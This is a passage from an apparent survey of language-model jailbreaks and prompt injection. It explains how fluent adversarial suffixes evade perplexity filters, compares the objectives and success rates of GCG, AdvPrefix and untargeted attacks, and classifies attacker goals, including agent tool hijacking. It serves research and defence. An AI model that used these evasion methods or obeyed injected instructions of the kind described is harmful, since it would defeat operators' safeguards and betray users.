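The same filters rejected harmless instructions from AlpacaEval, a standard test set. The plain filter rejected 6.3% on average and the windowed filter 8.9%. The windowed rate ranged from 2.5% with ChatGLM as the scoring model to 16% with Guanaco. Jain and colleagues consider it untenable to drop about one harmless request in ten and suggest passing rejected prompts to other defences instead of discarding them.

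### Fluency in the attacker's objective

An attacker who knows about the filter can search for text that is both effective and predictable. Jain and colleagues simulated this by adding a perplexity term to the quantity that GCG tries to minimise:

L = (1 − α) · L_target + α · L_ppl.

L_target is low when the model is likely to comply, L_ppl is low when the attack text has low perplexity, and α sets the balance between them. GCG's search could not keep both terms low. With a small α, almost all the prompts passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. With a larger α, the attack did worse than sending the harmful request unaltered. Halving the length of the attack string raised the share that passed the windowed filter from 17% to 32%. Jain and colleagues concluded that evading a perplexity filter could be difficult, but left open whether better search methods would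 change this.

A better method appeared within weeks. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, build the suffix from left to right, as a language model writes. They score each candidate for the next token, x, by

w · log p(y* | prompt so far, x) + log p(x | prompt so far),

where y* is a compliant opening to the reply and w is a weight. The first term favours tokens that make compliance more likely, and the second favours tokens that a writer might plausibly use next. The balance between them adjusts to the context. After the word "by", many continuations are about equally plausible, so the first term largely decides. After "by inject", almost the only plausible continuation is "ing", so the second term does.

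Their results for suffixes made and tested on Vicuna-7B were as follows.

| Method | Perplexity of suffix | ASR without filter | ASR with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 287,884 | 96.4% | 0% |
| GCG with a perplexity term | 1,143 | 86.9% | 21.1% |
| AutoDAN | 12 | 88.0% | 88.0% |

The filter rejected suffixes that scored above 884, a cut-off that also rejected 10% of more than 20,000 ordinary user prompts. The median ordinary prompt scored 126, so AutoDAN's text was much more predictable than what people write. A filter strict enough to push AutoDAN's success rate below 60% would have rejected over 90% of ordinary prompts. Zhu and colleagues counted successes by keyword matching, which they found overstated the rate by about 10% on this model, but this doesn't change the finding that the filter made no difference.

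Guo, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *COLD-Attack*, treat fluency as one constraint among several. They look for a text y such that

c₁(y) = c₂(y) = … = c_m(y) = 1,

where each c equals 1 if y meets a particular condition and 0 otherwise. The condition for c₁ is that the attack works and for c₂ that the text is fluent. The attacker can add others, for example that y means the same as the original request, or that it fits between the sentences before and after it. Guo and colleagues argue that fluency alone does not make an attack stealthy. A defender could remove a fluent suffix by cutting off the end of the prompt, but could not do this to an attack spread through a rewritten request.

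The formula treats some of the four properties as separate choices, which is more useful for classification than a single scale from gibberish to prose. The condition on meaning resembles the closeness constraint in older attacks on text classifiers, but here the attacker adopts it to avoid detection.

### Filters since 2025

Later work confirms that filters catch GCG and shows that a well-chosen window also catches other attacks. A second attack from 2023, by Liu and colleagues, is also called AutoDAN. It starts from jailbreak templates written by people and evolves variants of them. Its prompts looked fluent when scores were averaged over the whole prompt, but Mura and colleagues explain that the long template dominates the average. When they used a sliding window instead, success rates fell to near zero for Liu's AutoDAN, GCG and two other attacks that add optimised suffixes, and only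 0.5% of harmless prompts exceeded the cut-off.

That error rate is much lower than those of 2023, but it may not hold in general use. Mura and colleagues set the cut-off using 600 harmless prompts from instruction and chat datasets, so 0.5% is three prompts. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that code, web addresses and mathematics may cause many false alarms. Mura and colleagues also devised an attack that only swaps words for near-synonyms, which was about as hard for their filter to detect as the original requests.

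Other attacks add a suffix that gets past the filter. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) reports that the suffixes its search finds have a median perplexity of 23, compared with 29,885 for GCG's. A filter with a cut-off of 1000 for the whole prompt stopped most GCG attacks but missed these. Scoring the prompt in windows probably wouldn't have helped much, because the suffix itself is predictable. The Gemini report compares two automated attacks that plant instructions in outside data. A perplexity filter worked extremely well against the one that produces unreadable text but poorly against the one that produces readable text.

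Adversarial text usually has higher perplexity than genuine text, but for some kinds of text the relation reverses. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) tests documents that a program writes to spoil the answers of a system that looks up information before replying. The measure is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial document has a higher perplexity than a randomly chosen genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC was 0.548 for general questions, 0.760 for questions that require combining several facts, and 0.197 for financial questions. In the financial set, average perplexity was 11.4 for adversarial documents and 20.1 for genuine ones. Rejecting unusually predictable documents instead would remove some of the most reliable genuine passages.

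*LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) covers 28 handwritten jailbreak methods and suggests that perplexity performs "reverse detection" on them, because the jailbreaks read smoothly and harmless prompts have relatively high perplexity.

*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) reports that a perplexity filter flagged none of 3,000 test records, 346 of which were successful jailbreaks. The records reuse 100 prompts from public sources, so they are not 3,000 independent tests. The paper also defines the "semantic jailbreaks" it studies partly by their normal perplexity, so a filter for abnormal perplexity could hardly have caught them. The result does show that jailbreaks of this kind are in public circulation and still work on open-weight models of 14 to 35 billion parameters.

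### A common constraint for comparing attacks

A comparison of attacks can also set a limit on perplexity that every attack must meet. If one attack may use gibberish and another must produce prose, their success rates do not show which search is better. Boreiko and colleagues point out in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) that many attacks already keep perplexity low, which makes it a de facto constraint. But perplexity scores from different language models are not comparable, and it is hard to explain why a model gives a particular score.

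Their solution is to replace the language model with a table of counts. An n-gram is a run of n tokens. Boreiko and colleagues use pairs, which they counted in about a trillion tokens of text. Leaving aside an adjustment for pairs that never occur, the probability of token b after token a is

p(b | a) = count(a followed by b) / count(a).

If "film" occurs 1,000 times and "review" follows it 50 times, the probability of "review" after "film" is 0.05. These probabilities go into the usual perplexity formula, and an attack meets the constraint if no window of eight tokens scores above 38,276. This limit is less lax than it looks beside a cut-off of 1,000, because a model that uses only one earlier token predicts poorly and gives ordinary text high scores too.

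Boreiko and colleagues adapted existing attacks to meet the constraint and compared how much computation they used. Success rates against recent safety-trained models were lower than earlier papers had reported, but attacks that search over tokens still did clearly better than attacks in which a language model writes the prompt. They also found from the counts that the effective attacks used rare pairs. Some of these pairs never occurred in the counted text, and others were typical of code or Reddit posts.

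This allows a fairer comparison than using a different scoring model in every paper, but it is a weak test of fluency. An attack made entirely of common pairs can meet the constraint and still be unreadable or incoherent. The counts also depend on the language of the text they come from, and the constraint rejects a large share of harmless prompts in Finnish.

### Whether fluency can stand for "machine-made"

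In early 2023, sorting jailbreaks by fluency gave nearly the same groups as sorting them by whether a person or a program wrote them. Zhu and colleagues sort existing jailbreaks by readability and length, and find that the automated ones are either unreadable or readable but only a few tokens long. People wrote the long, readable ones. Some researchers still write as if the two classifications matched. Pratap and colleagues, for example, describe the output of automated attacks as statistically unusual, yet they include PAIR, in which a language model writes readable prompts.

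Encoded requests are a difficult case for this view. A person can encode a request in a simple cipher with pencil and paper, and the result is not fluent by any ordinary standard. It would probably have a high perplexity under a small model like GPT-2, since irregular symbols and foreign words raised the perplexity of harmless prompts. Alon and Kamfonas suggested trying their detector on ciphers but did not do so. The perplexity might be lower than expected if the attacker surrounds the cipher with a long explanation in plain English, or if the scoring model can decode the cipher and so predict what comes next.

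*Broken-Token* (2025) proposes a different test for such prompts: counting characters per token. Ciphers and misspellings break familiar words into smaller tokens. If a 60-letter request takes 15 tokens in English and 30 in cipher, the average falls from four characters per token to two. The two tests can disagree, because a GCG suffix may consist of long, familiar tokens in an improbable order. It would then have high perplexity but a normal number of characters per token.

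Automated searches that produce fluent prompts are the opposite case, and AutoDAN's suffixes, with a perplexity of 12, are the plainest example. Together the cases fill every combination of origin and fluency:

| Origin | Not fluent | Fluent |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | Request in cipher | Role-play request |
| Found by automated search | GCG suffix | AutoDAN suffix |

Fluency therefore does not reliably show whether a person or a machine wrote a prompt. Low perplexity is no evidence that a person wrote it. High perplexity is some evidence of a search like GCG's, especially in a long prompt, but this evidence is weak where attacks are rare. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 carries a GCG suffix, and a filter catches every such prompt but also rejects 10% of the others, as the cut-off of 884 did. Out of 1,000 prompts, it would flag about 101, of which 100 would be ordinary. Even if the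 filter wrongly rejected only 0.5% of ordinary prompts, five of every six flagged prompts would be ordinary.

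## Targeted and untargeted attacks

Researchers classify attacks by how specific an output the attacker needs. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a specified output or kind of output. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model departs from correct or permitted behaviour in any way. Both terms come from research on image classifiers, where they have exact meanings, but they become ambiguous when the model writes text.

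### Image classifiers

An image classifier assigns a probability to each class on a fixed list and answers with the most probable one. In *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification*, Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt (2020) describe an attacker who adds a small change δ to an image x of class y. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong class t beforehand and succeeds only if the model answers t. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any answer other than y.

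In terms of probabilities, the targeted attacker looks for

max over δ of log p(t | x + δ),

and the untargeted attacker looks for

min over δ of log p(y | x + δ).

Both must keep δ small, just as the older attacks on text had to stay close to the original.

Suppose an attack on a picture of a stop sign makes the classifier assign a probability of 0.40 to a give-way sign, 0.35 to a stop sign, 0.15 to a speed-limit sign and 0.10 to everything else. The classifier outputs "give way", so the attack has succeeded if it was untargeted but failed if its target was the speed-limit sign.

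Because the probabilities add up to 1, the two objectives are closely related:

1 − p(y | x + δ) = Σ over c ≠ y of p(c | x + δ).

Lowering the probability of the right class is the same as raising the combined probability of all the wrong ones. Every targeted success is therefore also an untargeted success, so an untargeted attack can't be harder than a targeted one. Machado and colleagues note that targeted attacks usually take more computation. In their table of 33 entries for attack algorithms, they mark 18 as targeted, five as untargeted and ten as usable either way. For those ten, whether an attack is targeted depends on how someone uses the algorithm.

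### Why text is different

An image classifier's output is wrong if it is any class on the list except the correct one. A language model can write any string of tokens, and these strings are harder to sort into right and wrong.

One difficulty with untargeted attacks is that many strings give the same answer. If the right answer to a question is "Paris", then "It is Paris" is right too, so an attacker who makes the first string less likely may only have made the model wordier. A model can also refuse in many ways, so driving the probability of one refusal to zero doesn't make it comply. Some requests, such as one for a poem, have no single right answer to move away from.

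Another difficulty is that the alternatives to a refusal have little in common, since they include dangerous instructions, an insult, a change of subject and a row of random tokens. An untargeted attack on an image classifier succeeds if it produces any wrong class, but a jailbreaker gains nothing from random tokens. Shayegani and colleagues separate jailbreaks from attacks on classifiers for a similar reason, which is that attacks on classifiers cause errors while jailbreaks produce unsafe outputs. A dangerous answer need not contain any error, and is generally more useful to the attacker without one.

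The terms become precise again if the attacker or tester states a success set, the set of model outputs that count as success for the attacker. Call it W. The probability that an adversarial prompt P′ succeeds on one attempt is

P(success) = Σ over R in W of p(R | P′),

where R runs over the possible responses. In the image case, W contains only t for a targeted attack and every class except y for an untargeted one. The formula works for text as well, but someone has to decide which responses belong to W. In practice a judge does this, one response at a time.

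### Four success sets

Researchers have used at least four success sets for language models. From narrow to wide, they are:

- a fixed opening phrase, where the response must begin with particular words;
- fulfilment of one request, where the response must supply what the original request sought, in any words;
- any unsafe output, where the response must contain something unsafe, whether or not the attacker requested it;
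- any departure from the correct or expected answer.

The formal definition of a jailbreak in the opening section is based on whether the model fulfils one request. The other three sets can give very different success rates for the same attack. Suppose attacks 1 and 2 are used on the same model with the same harmful request, and the model responds with the probabilities in each attack's column.

| Output | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
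|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Harmless non-answer | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Requested content with the fixed opening | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Requested content in other words | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Other unsafe content | 0.15 | 0.05 |

Adding up the outputs in each success set gives the probability of success:

| Success set | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed opening phrase | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Fulfilment of the request | 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.35 | 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35 |
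| Any unsafe output | 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.50 | 0.35 + 0.05 = 0.40 |
| Any departure from refusal | 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.60 | 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.45 |

Attack 1's success probability ranges from 0.10 to 0.60 depending on the success set, although the model's behaviour is the same in every row. The choice of success set also changes which attack looks better. Attack 2 succeeds three times as often as attack 1 if the response must begin with the fixed phrase, equally often if it must fulfil the request, and less often under the two wider sets.

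Repeated attempts hide much of this difference. If an attacker tries attack 1 ten times and the results are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, for the fixed opening and over 98% for each of the other sets.

In this simplified example, every response with the fixed opening goes on to supply the requested content. A real model may begin by agreeing to help and then refuse or ramble. Such a response belongs to the narrowest set but not to the next one, so the four sets are not always nested.

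Success sets also apply to prompt injections. Shayegani and colleagues give the example of a seller who hides adversarial text in a product page so that a customer's shopping assistant recommends the product. The success set contains every reply that recommends this product, whatever its wording. A garbled answer is outside the set because it does not help the seller.

### Affirmative openings

GCG's objective is to make a compliant, or affirmative, opening as likely as possible, which corresponds to the narrowest of the four sets. Xiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Target Attack*, write out this objective token by token. With q for the harmful request, s for the suffix and y₁* to y_k* for the tokens of the opening, the attacker looks for

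min over s of −Σ log p( yᵢ* | q, s, y₁*, …, yᵢ₋₁* ).

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so minimising the sum of the tokens' negative log probabilities maximises the probability of the whole phrase. If the model gives the four tokens of an opening probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, the whole phrase has a probability of about 0.32.

This objective is convenient because a program can calculate the probability of a fixed phrase exactly and use the model's gradients to find changes to the suffix that would raise it. There is no such direct calculation for whether the model will supply the requested content, so the attacker relies on the model to continue as it began.

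But the affirmative opening is only a stand-in for harmful content. A response can begin with it and contain nothing harmful. Huang and colleagues report in *Untargeted Jailbreak Attack* that fixed-target attacks often produce repetitions or corrupted tokens instead of usable answers. A response can also supply the requested content without the opening. For attack 1 in the example, GCG's objective reflects the 0.10 but not the 0.25, although either outcome would satisfy the attacker equally.

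A fixed phrase may also be very hard to elicit from a model that would normally refuse. In an example from Xiu and colleagues, the search raised the natural logarithm of a fixed response's probability from −52.63 to −39.07. This made the response about 770,000 times more likely, but its probability was still only about 1 in 10¹⁷, so an attacker who needed that exact response would have failed. Researchers use the fixed phrase to guide the search, but they have a judge score the output, so an attack can succeed without producing the phrase.

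Another attack, AdvPrefix, widens the search from one opening to a curated set of them. At each point it works on whichever opening is currently the most likely:

min over s of min over j of −log p( y*ⱼ | q, s ),

where y*ⱼ is the j-th opening in the set. This is a reasonable shortcut. If none of the m openings is the beginning of another, the probability that the response starts with any of them is the sum of their probabilities, which lies between the largest one and m times the largest.

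Xiu and colleagues tested both attacks at their recommended settings on five open-weight models, using 100 requests from AdvBench. With GPT-4 as the judge, the average ASR was 45% for GCG and 89% for AdvPrefix. This supports the criticism of GCG's single opening, but it does not show how much of the gain came from having more openings, since better-chosen ones may also have helped.

### Targets that change during the search

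Xiu and colleagues themselves go further by choosing new targets as the search proceeds. In each round they sample several responses from the model, keep the one that a judge rates most harmful and adjust the suffix to make its beginning more likely. They then sample again. If R₁ to R_N are the sampled responses and J is the judge's score for harmfulness, the target for the round is

R* = the Rᵢ with the highest J(Rᵢ).

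An early target may be a harmless response that is less of a refusal than the others. Moving the model towards it can make more harmful responses possible in the next round.

This places the attack between GCG and attacks that have no target text. The search works towards one specific text within each round, as GCG does, but that text can change between rounds, and the attacker accepts whatever the judge scores highly.

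A target drawn from the model's own responses should be easier to reach than one imposed from outside. In the example where the fixed response had a log-probability of −52.63, a sampled response started at −36.68, which makes it about 8 million times more probable. Xiu and colleagues describe it as 1.4 times higher, but that is the ratio of the logarithms. The comparison is fair only if the two texts are about equally long, because every extra token lowers a text's probability.

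The measured results of Xiu and colleagues are less clear-cut. On AdvBench, their attack's average ASR was between 87% and 91%, depending on which of three judges scored the responses. They report a lead of over 15% over earlier methods, but in the same tests an older adaptive attack, which they class among the methods with externally defined objectives, averaged between 88% and 94%. On HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, the attack with changing targets was ahead of the older attack under two judges (65% to 58%, and 82% to 68%) and slightly behind under the third (86% to 88%). A predefined objective evidently does not prevent a high success rate. Changing targets may help more with speed, since they report that their attack took between a half and a twenty-sixth of the time that the compared methods took.

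### From "untargeted" to "nontextual target"

Huang and colleagues removed the target text altogether. In *Untargeted Jailbreak Attack*, which appeared in October 2025 and still had that title in March 2026, the attacker looks for

max over P′ of J( M(P′) ),

where M(P′) is the model's response to the adversarial prompt and J is a judge's estimate of the probability that the response is unsafe. The objective does not mention an opening or any other wording. Its success set is any unsafe output.

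The attack was tested on five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: versions of Llama 3, Qwen3, Mistral, Vicuna and Gemma 2. Its average attack success rate on AdvBench was 77.6% according to GPTFuzzer, a classifier that takes only the response as input, and 78.4% according to the HarmBench classifier, which takes a prompt as well as the response. GCG averaged 30% and 21%, respectively.

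This comparison limited every attack to 100 rounds of search, which disadvantaged methods that start slowly. AdvPrefix had an ASR of 40% on Llama 3 with GPTFuzzer as the judge, compared with 75% when Xiu and colleagues ran it on the same model at its recommended settings. Comparing attacks by running time is more informative. On Llama 3, Huang and colleagues' attack took 6.9 hours and had an average ASR of 85.5% across the two judges. COLD-Attack, which aims at a fixed target, took 8.1 hours when they let it run for 300 rounds and averaged 52.5%. Removing the target text therefore probably helped, but by less than the comparison with GCG suggests.

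The size of the advantage also depends on the judge. GPTFuzzer both guided the search and scored the results, so a high score could partly reflect its own mistakes. Huang and colleagues therefore had three other models judge Llama 3's responses.

| Attack | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 81% | 30% | 45% |
| COLD-Attack | 86% | 58% | 42% |
| PAIR | 88% | 43% | 64% |
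| ECLIPSE | 93% | 61% | 38% |
| Untargeted Jailbreak Attack | 92% | 61% | 78% |

The attack was clearly ahead only under Claude Sonnet 4.5. ECLIPSE, an earlier attack that can add text of any length, matched or slightly beat it under the other two.

GPTFuzzer and the HarmBench classifier correspond roughly to different success sets. GPTFuzzer sees only the response, so it can judge whether the response is unsafe but not whether it fulfils a particular request. The HarmBench classifier also sees the request, so it can judge both. Since a response that fulfils a harmful request is also unsafe, the HarmBench classifier would never count more successes than GPTFuzzer if each judge applied its success set perfectly. But it did count more in six of the ten combinations of model and dataset. For Vicuna on HarmBench requests, it gave a success rate of 89%, compared with 69% for GPTFuzzer. The success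 set a judge applies in practice can therefore differ considerably from the one its designers intended.

A later version of the paper has a new title, *NonTextual Target Attack*, and a new constraint. The attacker now looks for

max over P′ near P of J( M(P′) ),

where P is the original request. This version reports an average ASR of 96.8% on AdvBench, again with 100 rounds of search. The two versions tested different sets of models, so the rise from about 78% does not measure the effect of the constraint.

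The constraint indirectly addresses a weakness of the earlier objective. An attacker who wants an answer to P gains little from an unsafe response about something else, yet J counts such a response in full, as with the 0.15 for other unsafe content in the worked example. If P′ stays close to P, an unsafe response is more likely to be about the right subject, but J still doesn't measure whether it answers P. PromptRobust also keeps the altered text close to the original, but only so that the right answer stays the same.

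The new name is a reminder that an attack can have a target without aiming for a specific text. Both names are defensible under the usual definitions. The attack can be called targeted because it seeks a particular kind of output, an unsafe one, or untargeted because any unsafe output departs from permitted behaviour.

### Wrong answers

*Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (2025) studies the irrelevant sentence from the opening section, which is a plainer case of an untargeted attack. The attacker has no particular wrong answer in mind, so if the right answer to a problem is 12, an answer of 11 or 500 would be an equal success.

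The criterion "any departure from the correct answer" is easy to apply here because the problem has one right answer and a program can check it. The wording of the response hardly matters. Few language model tasks are closer to image classification.

Models also make mistakes when nobody attacks them, so an error rate under attack means little without the rate for the unaltered problems. Suppose a model gets 4% of a set of problems wrong, and 10% after the attacker adds a sentence. An attack success rate (ASR) of 10% would include errors the model would have made anyway. The added sentence raised the error rate by 6 percentage points, to 2.5 times the original rate.

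Researchers sometimes try to avoid this by attacking only problems the model has already solved. That is not enough if the model's answers vary from run to run. A model that solves a problem nine times in ten will fail one rerun in ten without any attack, and researchers will count each of those failures as a successful attack. They can correct for this by rerunning the unaltered problems as often as the altered ones.

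Chance is less likely to explain the success of a targeted attack. If the attacker needs the model to answer "500", the model will hardly ever do so by accident. Ten such answers in 100 attempts would be strong evidence that the attacker can control the output, whereas ten assorted wrong answers might be ordinary mistakes.

An attack that exhausts a reasoning model's computing resources can succeed even if the model answers correctly. Iyer and colleagues put service disruption in its own category because it affects availability rather than content.

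### Whether the distinction is a matter of degree

The jailbreaks in this section form a sequence in which the attacker commits to less and less of the wording in advance.

| Attack | What the search makes more likely | Source of the target text |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | One affirmative opening | Chosen in advance |
| AdvPrefix | The likeliest of several openings | Chosen in advance |
| Dynamic Target Attack | The most harmful response in the latest sample | The model's own responses |
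| Untargeted Jailbreak Attack | Any response that a judge scores as unsafe | None |
| NonTextual Target Attack | The same, using a prompt near the original request | None |

This sequence is the main reason to treat the distinction as one of degree. An attacker could aim for one opening, ten, or every phrase in which a model might agree to help, and no particular number marks where the attack stops being targeted. The renamed paper also supports this view, since the description of its attack changed from "untargeted" to having a "target" while the attack's score for responses stayed essentially the same.

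One could even put a number on the degree by calculating how improbable the success set is before the attack:

specificity = −log P( response in W | original request ).

If a model gives a certain opening once in a million responses and some unsafe output once in a thousand, the specificities are 13.8 and 6.9. Specificity would describe how far the attacker has to move the model, which is more useful than the size of the set of target outputs, since even a narrow set can contain endless rewordings. But it would also depend on the model, because further safety training would make both outcomes rarer and the same attack look more targeted.

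A single scale also has trouble comparing aims when neither success set contains the other. For example, one attacker may want abusive text and another the system prompt. The specificity formula would rank these aims only by how rare their outputs are, even though neither aim is a more general version of the other.

The best argument that targeted and untargeted attacks differ in kind comes from the formulas for image attacks. The targeted objective contains the class the attacker wants, t, while the untargeted objective contains the class the attacker wants to avoid, y. On this view, an attack is targeted if it aims for a fixed opening, a fulfilled request or any unsafe output, because each of these is a result to reach. An attack is untargeted only if it aims for a departure from the correct or expected answer. The later title of Huang and colleagues' paper would then be the accurate one.

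Scoring targeted and untargeted attacks requires different knowledge from the judge, even though avoiding y is mathematically the same as reaching any other class. To score an attack that aims at a leaked password, the judge needs to know the password but not what a good response would have been. To score an attack that aims at any wrong answer, the judge must know the right one. For open-ended requests, nobody may be able to supply the right answer, and the success rate of an untargeted attack in this strict sense then can't be measured.

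The difference in kind is therefore worth keeping for tasks with a checkable answer. For jailbreaks, the label "targeted" or "untargeted" gives a reader too little information, and researchers would do better to state the success set separately for the search and for the scoring, because the two often differ. GCG searches for one opening, but a judge usually scores it by whether the response is harmful. GCG is about as targeted as an attack can be if classified by its search, but it belongs in the same class as *Untargeted Jailbreak Attack* if classified by its published success rates.

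## Classification by the harm sought

This classification groups attacks by what the attacker wants, such as instructions for a crime, private data, or a service outage. It is separate from the distinction between targeted and untargeted attacks, which depends on how narrowly the attacker defines success.

The harm an attacker seeks and how narrowly the attacker defines success vary independently. Rao and colleagues use "performance degradation" both for making a model print a set phrase instead of doing its task, which is targeted, and for merely lowering its accuracy, which is untargeted. Two attackers can also define success equally narrowly but want different harms. One might want a particular password, and the other might want an agent (a model that can operate tools such as email or a payment system) to pay a particular account.

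### Two schemes from computer security

Researchers who classify attacks by harm often start from one of two older schemes. One consists of three properties a secure system should have. Confidentiality means only permitted people can read information, integrity means nobody can alter information or the system's behaviour without permission, and availability means permitted people can use the system when they need it. Extracting a system prompt breaches confidentiality, planting an instruction that makes a shopping assistant favour one seller breaches integrity, and overloading a server breaches availability.

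The other scheme, STRIDE, is a checklist of six threats whose initials spell its name. Iyer and colleagues derive their four goals from it as follows.

| Threat | Meaning | Corresponding goal |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | None |
| Tampering | Altering data or software | Harmful output ("safety and alignment bypass") |
| Repudiation | Denying an action that nobody can then prove | None |
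| Information disclosure | Revealing information to the wrong people | Leaked data |
| Denial of service | Making a system unusable | Disrupted service |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers one should not have | Hijacked systems and tools |

They leave out spoofing and repudiation because they think neither applies to attacks on a deployed model's input. That is debatable for spoofing, since a planted instruction may be disguised as a message from the operator. But the disguise is usually a means to one of the other goals, so omitting it from a list of goals matters little.

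Tampering matches harmful output less closely. A jailbreak does not alter any stored data or software, including the model's parameters. The victim may be someone with no connection to the system, such as a person the attacker uses the model to defraud. Both older schemes mainly describe damage to a system and the people who rely on it, whereas a jailbreaker may want a working system to do something its owner has forbidden.

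In the March 2025 edition of their NIST report, Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth attacker goal, "misuse enablement", to availability, integrity and privacy. It covers attacks that get round an owner's restrictions on how people may use a system. The report does not subdivide misuse by subject, because the same techniques tend to work whatever the forbidden content is.

In *Large Language Model Adversarial Landscape Through the Lens of Attack Objectives* (2025), Wang, Walter and colleagues use the same four goals. They argue that knowing what attackers want helps defenders decide what to protect first. They also call their taxonomy the first to classify attacks on language models by objective. This is doubtful, since Rao and colleagues classified jailbreaks by intent in 2023.

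### Where the lists of goals disagree

Rao and colleagues list only three attacker intents: information leakage, misaligned content generation and performance degradation. The last covers attackers who only want to make the system worse at its task, so it is partly a category for attacks that don't fit the other two. The table shows where five kinds of harm fall in three of the schemes.

| Harm | Rao and colleagues | Vassilev and colleagues | Iyer and colleagues |
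|---|---|---|---|
| Private data leaks | Information leakage | Privacy | Leaked data |
| Model writes forbidden content | Misaligned content | Misuse | Harmful output |
| Agent misuses a tool | No separate class | Integrity | Hijacked tools |
| Model gives a wrong answer | Performance degradation | Integrity | Disrupted service |
| Model gives no answer | Performance degradation | Availability | Disrupted service |

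The schemes agree most on leaks and forbidden content. They differ most on wrong answers, such as errors caused by adding an irrelevant sentence to a maths problem. None of the four goals in Iyer and colleagues' scheme is simply to cause an error, so they classify such attacks as service disruption. Six of the 26 classes in that category concern degraded answers or behaviour rather than overload. Their count of availability attacks therefore measures something different from a count based on the NIST definitions.

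Wang and colleagues leave the same boundary unclear within a single scheme. They define an integrity attack as one that produces incorrect or biased outputs, and an availability attack as one that makes a model unavailable or significantly degrades its performance. An attack that makes a model get half its answers wrong meets both definitions.

An attacker can use one technique to cause several kinds of harm, so the NIST index by Vassilev and colleagues lists direct attacks by a system's user under all four goals, and indirect prompt injection under every goal except misuse. NIST noted in June 2025 that the page where the index begins contains an error, but the chapter on indirect injection has headings for the same three goals. The index also lists supply-chain attacks beside the four goals, although a supply chain is a route into a system that an attacker could use for any of them.

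The American non-profit MITRE catalogues attacks on AI systems in *ATLAS* (2020). Version 2026.07 has 16 tactics, each describing something the attacker is trying to do at some point in an attack. Most are intermediate steps, such as gathering information, getting into the system or keeping access to it. The two closest to a final harm are exfiltration (stealing data) and impact, which covers damage to both integrity and availability. One attack can involve many tactics, so *ATLAS* is better suited to describing how an incident unfolded than to classifying each attack by a single goal.

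Within impact, the catalogue also distinguishes harms by victim. PromptRiskDB's *External Harms*, a page on a website that reproduces ATLAS entries, divides harms outside the attacked system into those to the organisation, its users and the general public. The NIST goals don't include this distinction. A leak of the operator's system prompt and a leak of a user's medical records are both privacy compromises, but the first harms the operator and the second harms the user.

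### Harmful output or harmful action

A model that misuses a tool also writes something, so Iyer and colleagues separate harmful output from hijacked tools by what has to happen for the attack to succeed. If the model only has to write harmful text, such as malware source code, the goal is harmful output. If the model has to carry out an action, such as calling a tool, writing a file or running code, the goal is hijacking. They justify this rule on the grounds that the two goals need different defences. Content filters can catch harmful text, while harmful actions call for limits on access and for sandboxes, which are closed environments where code can't damage anything outside.

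The distinction is useful because a harmful action doesn't require harmful text. An instruction to delete a folder or pay an invoice is ordinary office language and contains nothing that a filter for dangerous content is designed to block.

The rule is harder to apply to an agent that writes harmful code and then runs it. If the attacker wants a copy of the code, the attack succeeds once the agent writes it, even if the agent goes on to run it, and it counts as harmful output. If the attacker wants to destroy files on the agent's machine, the attack succeeds only when the code runs, and it counts as hijacking. The agent's log may look the same in both cases, so an investigator may not be able to tell from it which attack occurred.

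A chatbot that displays malware on the screen has produced harmful output, but a coding agent that saves the same malware to a file has performed a harmful action. Writing the file counts as an action even if the code never runs. A language model acts only by writing tokens that other software carries out, so the same response can be text in one product and an action in another. An attack's class therefore depends on the system it targets and can't be determined from the prompt alone.

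Testers can record both harmful output and harmful action instead of choosing between them. If an agent writes the harmful code in 40 of 100 attempts and runs it in 25, the attack success rate is 40% for output and 25% for action. A sandbox that contains 20 of those 25 runs would reduce the rate of damaging actions to 5% but leave the output rate at 40%. A tester who reported only one rate would miss either the benefit of the sandbox or the malware the agent still writes.

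In practice, the rule is enough to classify most attacks. Iyer and colleagues had a second model re-classify 200 attacks, and it assigned a different goal to 11 of them. In six of those, the two classifications differed on whether the attack sought an output or an action.

The rule doesn't specify how to classify leaks that involve an action, as when a planted instruction makes an agent email private files to the attacker. Iyer and colleagues found no class of indirect injection in the literature with leaked data as its goal, which they describe as a gap. Yet they classify the data-theft tests in InjecAgent and AgentDojo, two collections of tests for agents, as indirect injection aimed at leaking data. They may have counted similar attacks in the literature as hijacking, since they put nearly all their classes of indirect injection in that category.

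### Jailbreak or prompt injection

Authors have drawn the line between jailbreaks and prompt injections in at least three ways:

- **By the party attacked:** in a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and works against the operator's wishes. In an injection, someone else works against the user.
- **By the channel:** a jailbreak arrives in the user's own message, and an injection arrives in outside data.
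- **By the rule broken:** as in the opening section, a jailbreak gets past safety training, and an injection overrides instructions from the operator or user.

Iyer and colleagues classify attacks partly by channel. They define prompt injection as placing instructions in outside sources such as web pages, files and tool descriptions, which rules out direct injection.

Vassilev and colleagues combine the tests. They call an attack "direct prompting" if the attacker is the system's main user. A direct prompting attack is a jailbreak if its purpose is to get around restrictions on output, and a direct prompt injection if the user's instructions are added to more trusted ones, such as the system prompt. One attack can be both, for example if a user's instruction overrides a system prompt that forbids certain content. Indirect injection requires the attacker to control material that the model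 will read while it is running.

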